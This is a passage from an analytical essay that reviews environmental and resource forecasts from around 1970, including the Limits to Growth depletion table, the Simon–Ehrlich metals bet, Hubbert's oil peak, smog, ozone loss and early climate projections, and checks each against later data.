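Reserves are the part of a mineral's known deposits that companies could mine profitably at present prices. In *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, the US Geological Survey likens them to a "working inventory" of the mining companies. The wider term "resources" also covers ore that is too poor to mine profitably at present and deposits that geologists expect somebody to find.

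A higher price can turn poor ore into reserves without any new discovery. A tonne of rock that is 0.5 per cent copper contains five kilograms of the metal. If digging up and processing the rock costs $45, nobody will mine it when copper sells for $8 a kilogram, because the metal is worth only $40. At $10 a kilogram the metal is worth $50, and the deposit counts as part of the reserves. A cheaper process has the same effect. Miners now use leaching much more, in which a liquid trickles through the ore and dissolves the metal, and it can be profitable on rock that they would once have thrown away. Reserves can also shrink, for example when prices fall.

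Companies have little reason to look for ore they will not need soon. Drilling costs money now, and at an interest rate of 8 per cent a dollar earned in 40 years is worth less than five cents today. Reserves equal to a few decades of use are therefore normal, even for a metal in no danger of running out. Iron is an extreme case. According to the Hoover Institution, the world had 19 billion tonnes of iron ore reserves in 1950, mined about twice that amount over the next 50 years, and had 140 billion tonnes in 2000.

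### Two ways to calculate a lifetime

The simpler measure in the 1972 table is the number of years reserves would last if consumption stayed the same. This is s = R/C, where R is the reserves and C is annual consumption. For copper, s was 36 years.

Consumption was growing, however. If it grows continuously at a rate r, the amount that people use in the first T years is

C × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. The reserves run out when this amount equals R, which is the same as sC. Cancelling C and solving for T gives

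T = ln(rs + 1) / r

Meadows and colleagues used a growth rate of 4.6 per cent a year for copper, so r = 0.046 and, with s = 36, rs = 1.656. The natural logarithm of 2.656 is 0.977, and dividing by 0.046 gives about 21 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 180 and the copper lasts about 48 years. Five times as much copper lasts little more than twice as long because people are using it much faster by the end.

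The table shows the lifetimes, in years, that the book gave for eight materials. Ronald Bailey, an American science journalist, later wrote that the book had predicted these materials would run out by the dates in the last column.

| | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves | Bailey's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 |
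| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 1993 |

### Did the book predict the dates?

Greenpeace (2022) quotes Bailey's claim in an article defending *The Limits to Growth* and replies that the critics "simply invented false predictions". Bailey did not invent the numbers. Except for natural gas, his dates are exactly 1972 plus the book's figures for how many years each resource would last if consumption kept growing at the same rate and nobody added to the reserves. But he was wrong to present the results of that calculation as forecasts.

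Meadows and colleagues did not believe the second assumption, so they printed the column with five times the reserves. They also wrote that future supplies would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either measure could express. To illustrate this, they modelled chromium with changing prices, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. Chromium lasted 125 years in that model, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more. By comparison, it would last 95 years under steady growth in use and about 400 at constant use.

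Even so, the book's wording caused some of the confusion. The team used the term "probable lifetime" for how long each resource would last if use kept growing, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". A hurried reader could easily miss that this assumed constant reserves. The team also began the discussion with a passage, apparently a quotation, warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the end of the century even at higher prices. Matthew Simmons, whom Greenpeace quotes in the book's defence, was therefore wrong to write that the book did not contain "a single word" about a limit to any specific resource by 2000.

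Critics have used the table in different ways. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* used the column that assumes constant use, which gives later dates. Two writers in Foreign Affairs, whom Greenpeace quotes, reported in 2000 that, according to the book, only 550 billion barrels of oil remained and would run out by 1990, but the table lists 455 billion. The Wilson Quarterly's *Revisiting an alarmist classic* (2012) summarises an article in which Lomborg treated the exhaustion of oil, gas and copper as failed predictions. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts* was fairer, reporting that oil "could run out by 1992" but adding that the team had expected new discoveries.

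Donella Meadows complained about the misquotation in a 1995 column, after the journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote that the book had projected the end of oil by the 1990s. She had corrected him in person a few years earlier. He had told her that journalists looked things up in a database, so each repetition strengthened the rumour, and that she could only wait for the next one and publish a correction. She was right about the World3 scenarios, but her column did not mention the table the dates came from.

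The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici acknowledges the table and has a better defence. He points out that in 2000 oil companies declared reserves equal to about 40 years of use, and that nobody would say they were forecasting that oil would run out in 2040.

Meadows and colleagues forecast that in a hundred years "the great majority of the currently important nonrenewable resources will be extremely costly" if demand continued to grow exponentially. They said this would hold however optimistic one was about discoveries, technology, substitution and recycling. Their critics rarely quote this forecast, which is not due until about 2072. As early evidence, they reported that the price of lead had risen by 300 per cent in 30 years, apparently without allowing for inflation. American consumer prices nearly tripled over the same period.

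### What is left now

The next table compares reserves in 1970 with the latest figures. The latest figures for metals come from three USGS publications, *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026) and *Tin* (Friedline, 2026). Those for oil are approximate.

| | Reserves in 1970 | Reserves now | Production in 2025 | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 280 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 43 |
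| Gold | 11,000 tonnes | 66,000 tonnes | 3,300 tonnes | 20 |
| Tin | 4.4 million tonnes | More than 6 million tonnes | 290,000 tonnes | More than 20 |
| Oil | 455 billion barrels | About 1,700 billion barrels | About 35 billion barrels | About 50 |

All four would last longer at present rates of use than they would have in 1970, even though people have since used more than a trillion barrels of oil and mined more than 100,000 tonnes of gold. That is about twice as much gold as the book allowed for when it multiplied reserves by five.

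For copper, the assumption about growth in consumption mattered more than the one about reserves. The 712 million tonnes mined since 1970 and the 980 million still in reserve add up to six times the 1970 reserves, so even allowing for five times those reserves was too little. But if consumption had grown by 4.6 per cent a year, all of that copper would have run out in about 2022. Consumption actually grew by about 2 per cent a year, partly because builders and manufacturers switched to aluminium cables, plastic pipes and optical fibre. People gave up most uses of mercury, by contrast, largely to avoid poisoning.

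Exponential growth in consumption shortens the life of even large resources. Flanagan reports an estimate that known deposits hold 1.5 billion tonnes of copper and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion. Together these would last about 217 years at the present rate of mining, but only about 84 if mining grew by 2 per cent a year. Copper, unlike oil, can be recycled, and scrap already provides about 30 per cent of the American supply. But recycling cannot support endless growth either. Meadows and colleagues calculated that even if people recycled all chromium, demand growing at 2.6 per cent a year would exceed the supply after 235 years.

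### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Like World3's critics, Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, objected that this kind of arithmetic left out how people respond to rising prices. He argued that they would look for new supplies and substitutes, which would eventually make a scarce material cheaper than it had been before the shortage. He also argued that population growth would help in the long run, because more people would mean more inventors.

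Ehrlich, whose forecasts of mass famine had made him famous, expected a growing population to use up the best deposits and push up prices. Simon offered to bet against him and let him choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. According to Miller's (2014) review of Paul Sabin's book *The Bet*, Simon asked in *Social Science Quarterly* how often "a prophet" had to be wrong before people stopped believing in him. Ehrlich said he would accept the "astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in".

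Ehrlich consulted John Harte and John Holdren, two scientists at Berkeley who joined him in the bet, and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They and Simon signed the contract in October 1980. It covered the quantity of each metal that $200 would then buy, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Reason's *Ronald Bailey Picks Sides in the Wager* describes this as a futures contract, in which Simon promised to sell the metals in ten years at the old price. The terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect, because he could lose no more than $1,000, even if the metals became worthless, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

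Simon first proposed a stake of $10,000, and Ehrlich's side complained when he reduced it, according to Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy in HumanProgress's *Luck or Insight?*. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. The smaller stake saved Ehrlich's side more than $5,000. The cheque came with a sheet of metal prices but no note, according to *The Bet*, Weeks's (2014) review of Sabin's book.

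The payment implies that the basket lost 57.6 per cent of its real value. Pooley and Tupy give a fall of 36 per cent, probably because they used average prices for each year rather than the September prices in the contract. On annual averages, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent, but nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper than in 1980.

In a column published a few months later, Donella Meadows (1991) quoted Ehrlich as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything". He compared Simon to a man who jumps off a skyscraper and says, ten floors above the ground, that all is well so far. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but said he worried more about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people did to it. Simon offered another bet for $20,000, but they never agreed on terms. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider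 proposed betting on 15 trends, most of them environmental. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

### The bet in other decades

Simon was lucky in his starting date. The second oil shock had raised the price of metals and other goods that take a lot of energy to produce. The Independent Institute, citing Sabin, points out that copper was also unusually expensive because of strikes in Chile and political trouble in Zaire and Zimbabwe. Simon was lucky again in 1985, when the price of tin collapsed after an international cartel ran out of money to support it.

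To find out how lucky Simon had been, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated who would have won his bet with Ehrlich in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, but the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. He would have won 59 per cent of 25-year bets, with an average gain of 13.8 per cent.

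These results are a good reason not to treat the original bet as proof that resources can never become scarce, but they are much weaker evidence for Ehrlich's view. The 98 periods overlap, so a single boom affects many of them, and the data cover only about ten separate decades. The average gains are also small. A rise of 13.8 per cent over 25 years is about half a per cent a year, less than one would expect if the world were running out of these metals.

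Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and measured prices in hours of work instead of dollars. On this measure, Simon would have won 54.2 per cent of the time. The contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date. When they left out wartime years, the figure rose to 69.9 per cent. The exclusion helps Simon because demand for metals tends to rise in wartime and the wars after 2001 coincided with a boom in Chinese construction.

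Measuring prices in hours of work tests affordability rather than scarcity. According to Pooley and Tupy, an hour of blue-collar work bought nearly eight times as much of the five metals in 2019 as in 1900. This improved living standards, but it came mainly from higher wages, so a metal could become scarcer relative to other goods and still become easier for workers to afford.

Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) took each metal separately and found that the two men would have won about equally often. Ritchie thinks ten years was too short a test, and looked at the whole period since 1900. Real prices rose and fell without much of a trend, although the world came to produce 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This supports Simon's belief that supply would respond to demand, but not his stronger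 claim that materials would become steadily cheaper.

### What a price can measure

If growing scarcity raised the price of a metal by 2 per cent a year, it would cost 22 per cent more after ten years. The combined price of the five metals in the bet fell by more than twice that percentage in the 1980s, for reasons that had little to do with the amount of metal in the ground. A ten-year bet could therefore easily miss a real trend towards scarcity, or suggest one that did not exist. Including more metals over a longer period would only reduce this problem. The same five metals cost more in real terms in 2011 than in 1980, so Ehrlich would have won if the bet had ended in 2011.

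Donella Meadows reported an argument that the bet used the wrong measure, because prices had almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource was nearly gone. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on ore quality, the capital miners needed per tonne of metal, or the effort of finding new deposits. These would be better tests of the mechanism in World3. But the argument underestimates how far ahead traders look. If they expected copper to run out in twenty years, they could profit by buying it now and storing it, which would raise the price long before the mines were empty. Prices therefore reflect traders' best guess about future scarcity, which can be wrong.

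A metal's price also excludes any damage the mining company does not pay for, so a smelter that poisons a river can still sell copper cheaply. The bet therefore did not test Ehrlich's wider concern about pollution and the natural world. He made this point after he lost, but he had accepted metal prices as a test in 1980.

### Hubbert's peak

The most successful forecast of depletion in this period concerned American oil. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970 and then decline. He reasoned that output from a finite supply must start at zero and eventually return to zero, and that the area under the curve must equal the total amount of oil that companies can recover. He drew his first curve by hand. Later he used an equation in which annual production is

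dQ/dt = aQ × (1 − Q/U)

where Q is the oil produced so far, U is the total recoverable amount and a is a constant. Production grows almost exponentially at first, peaks when half the oil is gone (Q = U/2), and then falls as steeply as it rose.

Hubbert used two estimates of the total oil the United States would ever produce, 150 and 200 billion barrels, and the higher one gave a peak in about 1970. American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, about a sixth more than he had expected. By 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. For nearly forty years his forecast seemed very successful, and many people used the same method to predict an early peak in world production.

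Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, in which they pump water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release its oil. Geologists had long known the oil was there, but nobody could extract it at a profit, so it did not count as reserves. High oil prices after 2005 helped pay for the experiments. American output passed its 1970 level in 2018 and now exceeds 13 million barrels a day. The country has produced roughly 250 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil it would ever produce.

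M. King Hubbert correctly forecast a peak in American oil production, but the decline he expected to follow did not last. He also predicted that world production would peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production in 2000 was more than twice that and has grown since.

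## Forecasts about air, oceans and climate

A shortage of copper or oil raises its price, which gives companies a reason to find more. Clean air and a stable climate have no market price, so protecting them depended mostly on governments. The best-known warnings about them varied widely in accuracy. Warnings that city dwellers would need gas masks by 1980 and that the world would run out of oxygen were wrong. Chemists correctly warned in 1974 that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and governments banned it in time to prevent most of the harm. The world warmed by roughly as much as several scientists had calculated in the 1970s, although some people had predicted cooling.

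### Smog and gas masks

In January 1970 Life magazine predicted that within a decade people in cities would need gas masks to survive air pollution, and that by 1985 pollution would have halved the sunlight reaching the earth. Forecasts like these often had no named author. Awake! (1971), a magazine of the Jehovah's Witnesses, quoted unnamed scientists at an American research centre who expected "every man, woman and child in the hemisphere" to need a breathing helmet outdoors within 10 to 15 years.

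Ehrlich's smog disasters were scenarios. He imagined 90,000 deaths in Los Angeles in one, and in another, his story "Eco-Catastrophe!", nearly 200,000 people died in New York and Los Angeles in 1973. Kohn and Weir's timetable added 50,000 deaths in Chicago in the same week as the Los Angeles disaster. Smog had killed people before, though on a smaller scale. In December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London, and between 4,000 and 12,000 people died, at most about 0.15 per cent of the city's population. Ninety thousand deaths would have been about 1.3 per cent of Los Angeles County's population.

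By 1970 cars were the main source of smog in American cities. Time's *Fighting to Save the Earth from Man* blamed them for 60 per cent of urban air pollution, while the Pacific Tribune (1970), a Canadian communist newspaper, put their share in big cities at 85 per cent. Carmakers were about to sell models that gave off 37 per cent as much carbon monoxide as those of 1960. But Time explained that these engines ran hotter and so produced more nitrogen oxides, which react with unburnt petrol in sunlight to form smog.

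The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required carmakers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent. They got several extensions, but by about 1980 they had the three-way catalytic converter, whose metals take oxygen from nitrogen oxides and use it to burn carbon monoxide and leftover fuel. The Los Angeles region had 121 first-stage smog alerts in 1977 and none in 1999. National Geographic's *How the U.S. Cleared the Air* (2021) reports that American air has become 77 per cent cleaner since 1970, but the figure appears to measure emissions of six common pollutants rather than pollution in the air people breathe.

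Life correctly forecast that sunlight at ground level would decline, but it overstated the loss by a factor of at least ten. Sunlight fell by only a few per cent between the 1950s and the 1980s, and it has partly recovered in Europe and North America. The Clean Air Act may have saved Americans from needing gas masks, but an American law could not have protected sunlight worldwide. The world now burns about three times as much coal as in 1970, and Chinese and Indian cities went through decades of very severe pollution.

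Kenneth Watt, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, told Time in 1970 that at the present rate of nitrogen build-up, it was only a matter of time before the atmosphere filtered out the light. Nitrogen dioxide, the brown gas in smog, does absorb light, but it lasts only hours or days in the air, so it can't accumulate from year to year.

In *Impact on Human Beings of Day-to-Day Exposure to Pollution* (1970), Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the Clean Air Act, told the Senate that regular exposure to even low levels of pollution aggravated many illnesses. Later research supported him. A 1993 Harvard study of six American cities found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences.

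The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, estimates that air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths worldwide in 2023. It attributes about five million of these to outdoor air, or nearly 100,000 a week, which is more than Ehrlich imagined for Los Angeles. Most of the victims die of ordinary heart and lung diseases, so doctors can detect the effect only in statistics.

Ehrlich also forecast in a 1970 interview that air pollution was certain to kill hundreds of thousands of people within the next few years. He was probably right if he was counting deaths from slow illness as well as sudden disasters. The EPA later estimated that without the Clean Air Act, 205,000 more Americans would have died prematurely in 1990 alone.

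### DDT and the oxygen supply

In his half-satirical 1969 article, Short wrote that the breakup of one tanker full of the insecticide DDT in a storm would slow photosynthesis by microscopic sea plants. He said these plants made 90 per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen, and imagined six billion people choking for three weeks "on the fleeting oxygen in the air".

Scientists had already raised similar concerns about the oceans. In 1968 the biologist Charles Wurster reported in Science that DDT reduced photosynthesis in laboratory cultures of four species of marine plankton. The same year LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University, asked what would have happened if the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, had been carrying weedkiller. Wald repeated the concern about the oceans in Chicago. But Wurster saw large effects only at DDT concentrations of several parts per billion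 or more. Water can dissolve only about one part per billion, and the open sea contained a few parts per trillion at most.

Even if DDT had killed every plant in the sea, people would not have suffocated. The atmosphere holds about 1,200,000 billion tonnes of oxygen, and marine plants release roughly 130 billion tonnes a year. If they stopped, and everything else went on using oxygen at the same rate, the supply would last

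1,200,000 / 130 ≈ 9,000 years

This is still much too pessimistic, because animals and bacteria in the sea use almost all of that oxygen when they eat the plants. Without plants they would soon starve and stop using it. The most oxygen that life could ever use up depends on how much organic matter there is to eat or rot. Living things, soils and the organic matter dissolved in the sea contain roughly 3,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Turning 12 tonnes of carbon into carbon dioxide takes 32 tonnes of oxygen, so turning all of it would take

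3,500 × 32/12 ≈ 9,300 billion tonnes

or about 0.8 per cent of the oxygen in the air. If every living thing died and rotted completely, the air would have about as much less oxygen as it does at the top of a 70-metre hill. Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia University, published a similar argument in Science in June 1970. He concluded that if pollution did threaten humanity, something else would kill people long before they ran short of oxygen.

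The mistake was to confuse the oxygen produced each year with the oxygen already in the air. The air holds thousands of years' supply, so the share of each year's oxygen that comes from the sea matters little. That supply built up over hundreds of millions of years, as mud buried a small fraction of dead plants before they could rot. Burning fossil fuels reverses the process very slowly. Since about 1990, the atmosphere has had a measured loss of roughly 20 of every million oxygen molecules a year. At that rate, it would lose 1 per cent of its oxygen in 500 years.

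Kohn and Weir also reported a forecast by Ehrlich that hydrocarbons from polluted rivers would kill the oceans in the 1980s, leaving no fish. Fishing boats caught about 60 million tonnes of fish and shellfish at sea in 1970 and have caught around 80 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. Overfishing has damaged these stocks more than pesticides have. The UN's food agency classed about a tenth of them as overfished in 1974 and more than a third in recent years.

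DDT did harm wildlife by thinning the eggshells of birds of prey. The United States banned most uses in 1972, largely for that reason. Short joked that at the end of the world there would be eight billion people and one bald eagle. The world now has more than eight billion people, but bald eagles in the lower 48 American states have increased from about 400 breeding pairs in 1963 to more than 300,000 birds.

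### Chlorine and the ozone layer

The Village Voice's 1975 list of catastrophes included another threat to plankton, the loss of the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere where a three-atom form of oxygen absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The newspaper rated the probability "highly uncertain" and gave the possible result as the elimination of all life. The main threat to the ozone layer was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

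The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, had explained the danger in Nature in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

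The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. According to an essay by the website Human Progress, Rowland told his wife that the work was going very well but that he thought it meant "the end of the world". The essay calls Rowland the discoverer of the ozone hole, but nobody reported the hole until 1985.

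In 1975 The Village Voice reported that, by the best estimates, CFCs already released would remove 3 to 6 per cent of the ozone. A loss of 5 per cent would cause 8,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. By the early 1990s, average ozone worldwide was about 5 per cent lower than before 1980. The chemists' estimate was about the right size, but this loss does not confirm it exactly because it included the effects of later CFC emissions and a large volcanic eruption.

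In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. The 1974 theory had not predicted this because it left out the effect of clouds. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric science agency, explains in *NOAA, NASA release measurements of 2026 ozone hole* that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, which allows clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

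The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve production of the main CFCs. They tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996. The UN's Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had grown by 3 per cent a year instead. In their simulation the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, when summer sunlight in a city like Washington burns fair skin in about five minutes. The scenario shares a weakness with World3, because people in it keep making CFCs for decades after the damage is obvious. Governments would probably have acted at some point, but CFCs stay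 in the atmosphere so long that even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done lasting harm.

CFCs also trap heat. According to estimates quoted by IISD, a Canadian research institute, the protocol's original measures will prevent up to 1 °C of warming by 2050. A 2016 amendment covering the gases that replaced CFCs should prevent another 0.3 to 0.5 °C by 2100.

Human Progress argues that technical fixes like this one reduced pollution, not the warnings of the 1970s, since people kept using spray cans while companies changed what was in them. This is a good argument against forecasters who thought only an end to growth would help. But Molina and Rowland had warned about a particular gas. Companies replaced it worldwide because a treaty required them to, and governments negotiated the treaty because of the chemical evidence. Their warning therefore has as strong a claim as any from the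 period to be a self-defeating forecast.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

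The last two ozone holes differed so much that a single season is a poor guide to the recovery. The WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and Newman estimates that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The Ozone Secretariat notes that the ozone within it was also less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

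A more serious problem is that the protocol lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, on the assumption that very little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in its reference case. If this continues, recovery outside the polar regions could be delayed by about seven years.

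### Forecasts of an ice age

Few people in 1970 thought of carbon dioxide as pollution. The Pacific Tribune wrote that carbon dioxide and water vapour were "neither of them harmful within limits". Watt expected the climate to cool rather than warm. In a speech at Swarthmore College in the week of the first Earth Day, he said that the world had been "chilling sharply" for about twenty years. If present trends continued, he said, it would be four degrees colder by 1990 and eleven degrees colder by 2000, about twice the cooling needed to cause an ice age.

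Watt presumably meant degrees Fahrenheit, so eleven degrees would be about 6 °C. The trend at the time did not support his forecast. The northern hemisphere had cooled by only about 0.3 °C since the 1940s, and another thirty years at that rate would have added about 0.4 °C of cooling. To get from four degrees in 1990 to eleven in 2000, the cooling would have needed to double about every seven years. By 2000 the world was roughly half a degree Celsius warmer than in 1970.

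The most quoted article about global cooling is Peter Gwynne's "The Cooling World", a single page in Newsweek in April 1975. Gwynne reported the drop in northern temperatures and said that meteorologists disagreed about its cause but were almost unanimous that it would reduce harvests for the rest of the century. The world's annual grain harvest has more than doubled since then. In 2006 Newsweek admitted that the article had been spectacularly wrong about the near future.

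Such articles gave a misleading impression of what climate scientists thought. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) surveyed the scientific journals of 1965 to 1979 and classified 71 papers. Seven predicted cooling, 44 predicted warming and 20 were neutral. Counting papers is a crude way to measure opinion, and many climate scientists of the time said they did not know enough to predict anything. But the survey is good evidence that there was no scientific consensus on cooling for Newsweek to report.

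### How particles cool and carbon dioxide warms

The cooling theory was based on real physics. Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin and its best-known advocate, blamed particles from power plants, cars, burning fields and, in The Village Voice's words, "millions of feet tramping on dry soil". The most important particles form when sulphur in coal and oil burns to sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight back into space and make clouds brighter.

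Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the warm ground gives off. (Short wrote "ultraviolet", which is wrong.) Less heat escapes to space, so the surface warms until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. Scientists measure the extra heating in watts per square metre of the earth's surface, and for carbon dioxide it is approximately

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

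where C is the concentration and C₀ is the level before industry, about 280 parts per million. In 1970 the concentration was about 325, which gives 0.8 watts. It is now about 427, which gives 2.3.

Rain washes most particles out of the air in about a week, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The cooling from sulphur particles therefore depends on current emissions, while the warming from carbon dioxide depends on nearly all that people have ever emitted. When industry grew quickly after 1945, the particles increased at once. By 1970 they were offsetting very roughly one watt of heating per square metre, about as much as carbon dioxide was adding.

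Governments began to limit sulphur emissions after 1970. American emissions have fallen by more than 90 per cent, and China has cut its emissions steeply since about 2006. Particle pollution still offsets roughly one watt of heating per square metre, though estimates vary widely, while the heating from carbon dioxide has almost tripled since 1970. Cleaner air has saved many lives, but it has also removed some of the cooling that had counteracted the warming.

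In 1971 the NASA scientists Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as many particles in the air could cool the world by 3.5 °C, enough to start an ice age. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by only 0.8 °C. Schneider soon found that they had wrongly assumed particles would spread evenly around the globe and had underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. By 1975 he estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 3 °C of warming.

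The Village Voice also warned of overheating but mainly blamed the heat that engines and power plants give off directly. By one calculation, after 250 years this heat would equal the heat absorbed from the sun. That would require energy use to grow by about 4 per cent a year throughout. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, less than a fiftieth of the amount from carbon dioxide, which the article treated as a secondary problem.

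### The warming projections and how they scored

In 1972 John Sawyer of Britain's Meteorological Office predicted in Nature that carbon dioxide would warm the world by 0.6 °C by the end of the century. Broecker, who had dismissed the oxygen scare, asked in Science in August 1975 whether the world was "on the brink of a pronounced global warming". He thought a natural cooling cycle had hidden the effect of carbon dioxide since the 1940s and would soon reverse.

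| Forecast | Predicted change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Watt, 1970 | About 6 °C colder by 2000 | About 0.5 °C warmer |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.6 °C warmer by 2000 | About 0.5 °C warmer |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.8 °C above the pre-industrial level by 2000, and 1.1 °C by 2010 | About 0.8 °C around 2000, and just under 1 °C around 2010 |

Broecker was partly lucky. He took his natural cycle from a single Greenland ice core, and the cycle turned out not to apply to the whole world. He also left out the cooling particles and the other greenhouse gases, whose effects roughly cancelled out.

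In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3 °C, and probably by between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The forecast depends on a doubling and has no date, and the concentration has so far risen by only about half from its pre-industrial level. In 2021 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same best estimate, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

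Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those of Sawyer and Broecker. They first compared the predicted warming with temperatures up to 2017, and found that ten of the 17 were consistent with what had happened. But a projection can fail this test because its author misjudged future emissions, even if the physics was right. For the second test they therefore calculated

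implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in heating and 3.7 is the heating in watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They did this for each model and for the real world. Fourteen of the 17 passed.

The scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen considered most plausible in 1988 projected considerably faster warming than occurred, mainly because he expected more methane and CFCs in the air. The Montreal Protocol stopped the growth in CFCs. When his model's results are adjusted for the actual radiative forcing (the heating imposed on the climate), they are close to the observed warming.

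The world has warmed since 1970, contrary to the cooling forecasts. In 2024 it was 1.55 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the highest figure on record, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the 2025 Belém climate conference (2026). The figure for 2025 was about 1.4 °C. The average for 2023 to 2025 was about 1.2 °C above the 1970 level. Sawyer's rate of 0.2 °C a decade, continued beyond his end date, would have given 1.1 °C. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024, so the comparison makes the more alarming projections look slightly more accurate than they were.

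None of these scientists predicted that warming would end civilisation by 2000. Short came closer, writing that melting ice caps would raise the oceans by 300 feet and cover the land where two-thirds of humanity lived. If all the ice on earth melted, the sea would rise by a little over 200 feet, but this would take many centuries. Since 1970 it has risen about six inches.

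## Why some forecasts failed and others held

Most of the failed forecasts extended a trend without allowing for anything that might slow it. Those that held usually described a process that was unlikely to be reversed before the forecast date. Thirteen famous cases are too few to give a success rate, but they can help test explanations of failure, because a habit that successful forecasters also had cannot by itself explain why others failed.

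| Forecast | Due | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956: American oil production peaks, then declines | 1965–1970 | Production curve with a fixed total | Came true in part; the decline did not last |
| UN demographers, 1958: about 6.3 billion people | 2000 | Separate estimates of births and deaths | Came true |
| Snow, 1960: several nuclear weapons explode unless governments disarm | 1970 | Personal judgement | Did not come true |
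| Von Foerster, 1960: infinite population if growth continues as before | November 2026 | Curve fitted to past totals | Not tested, because growth changed |
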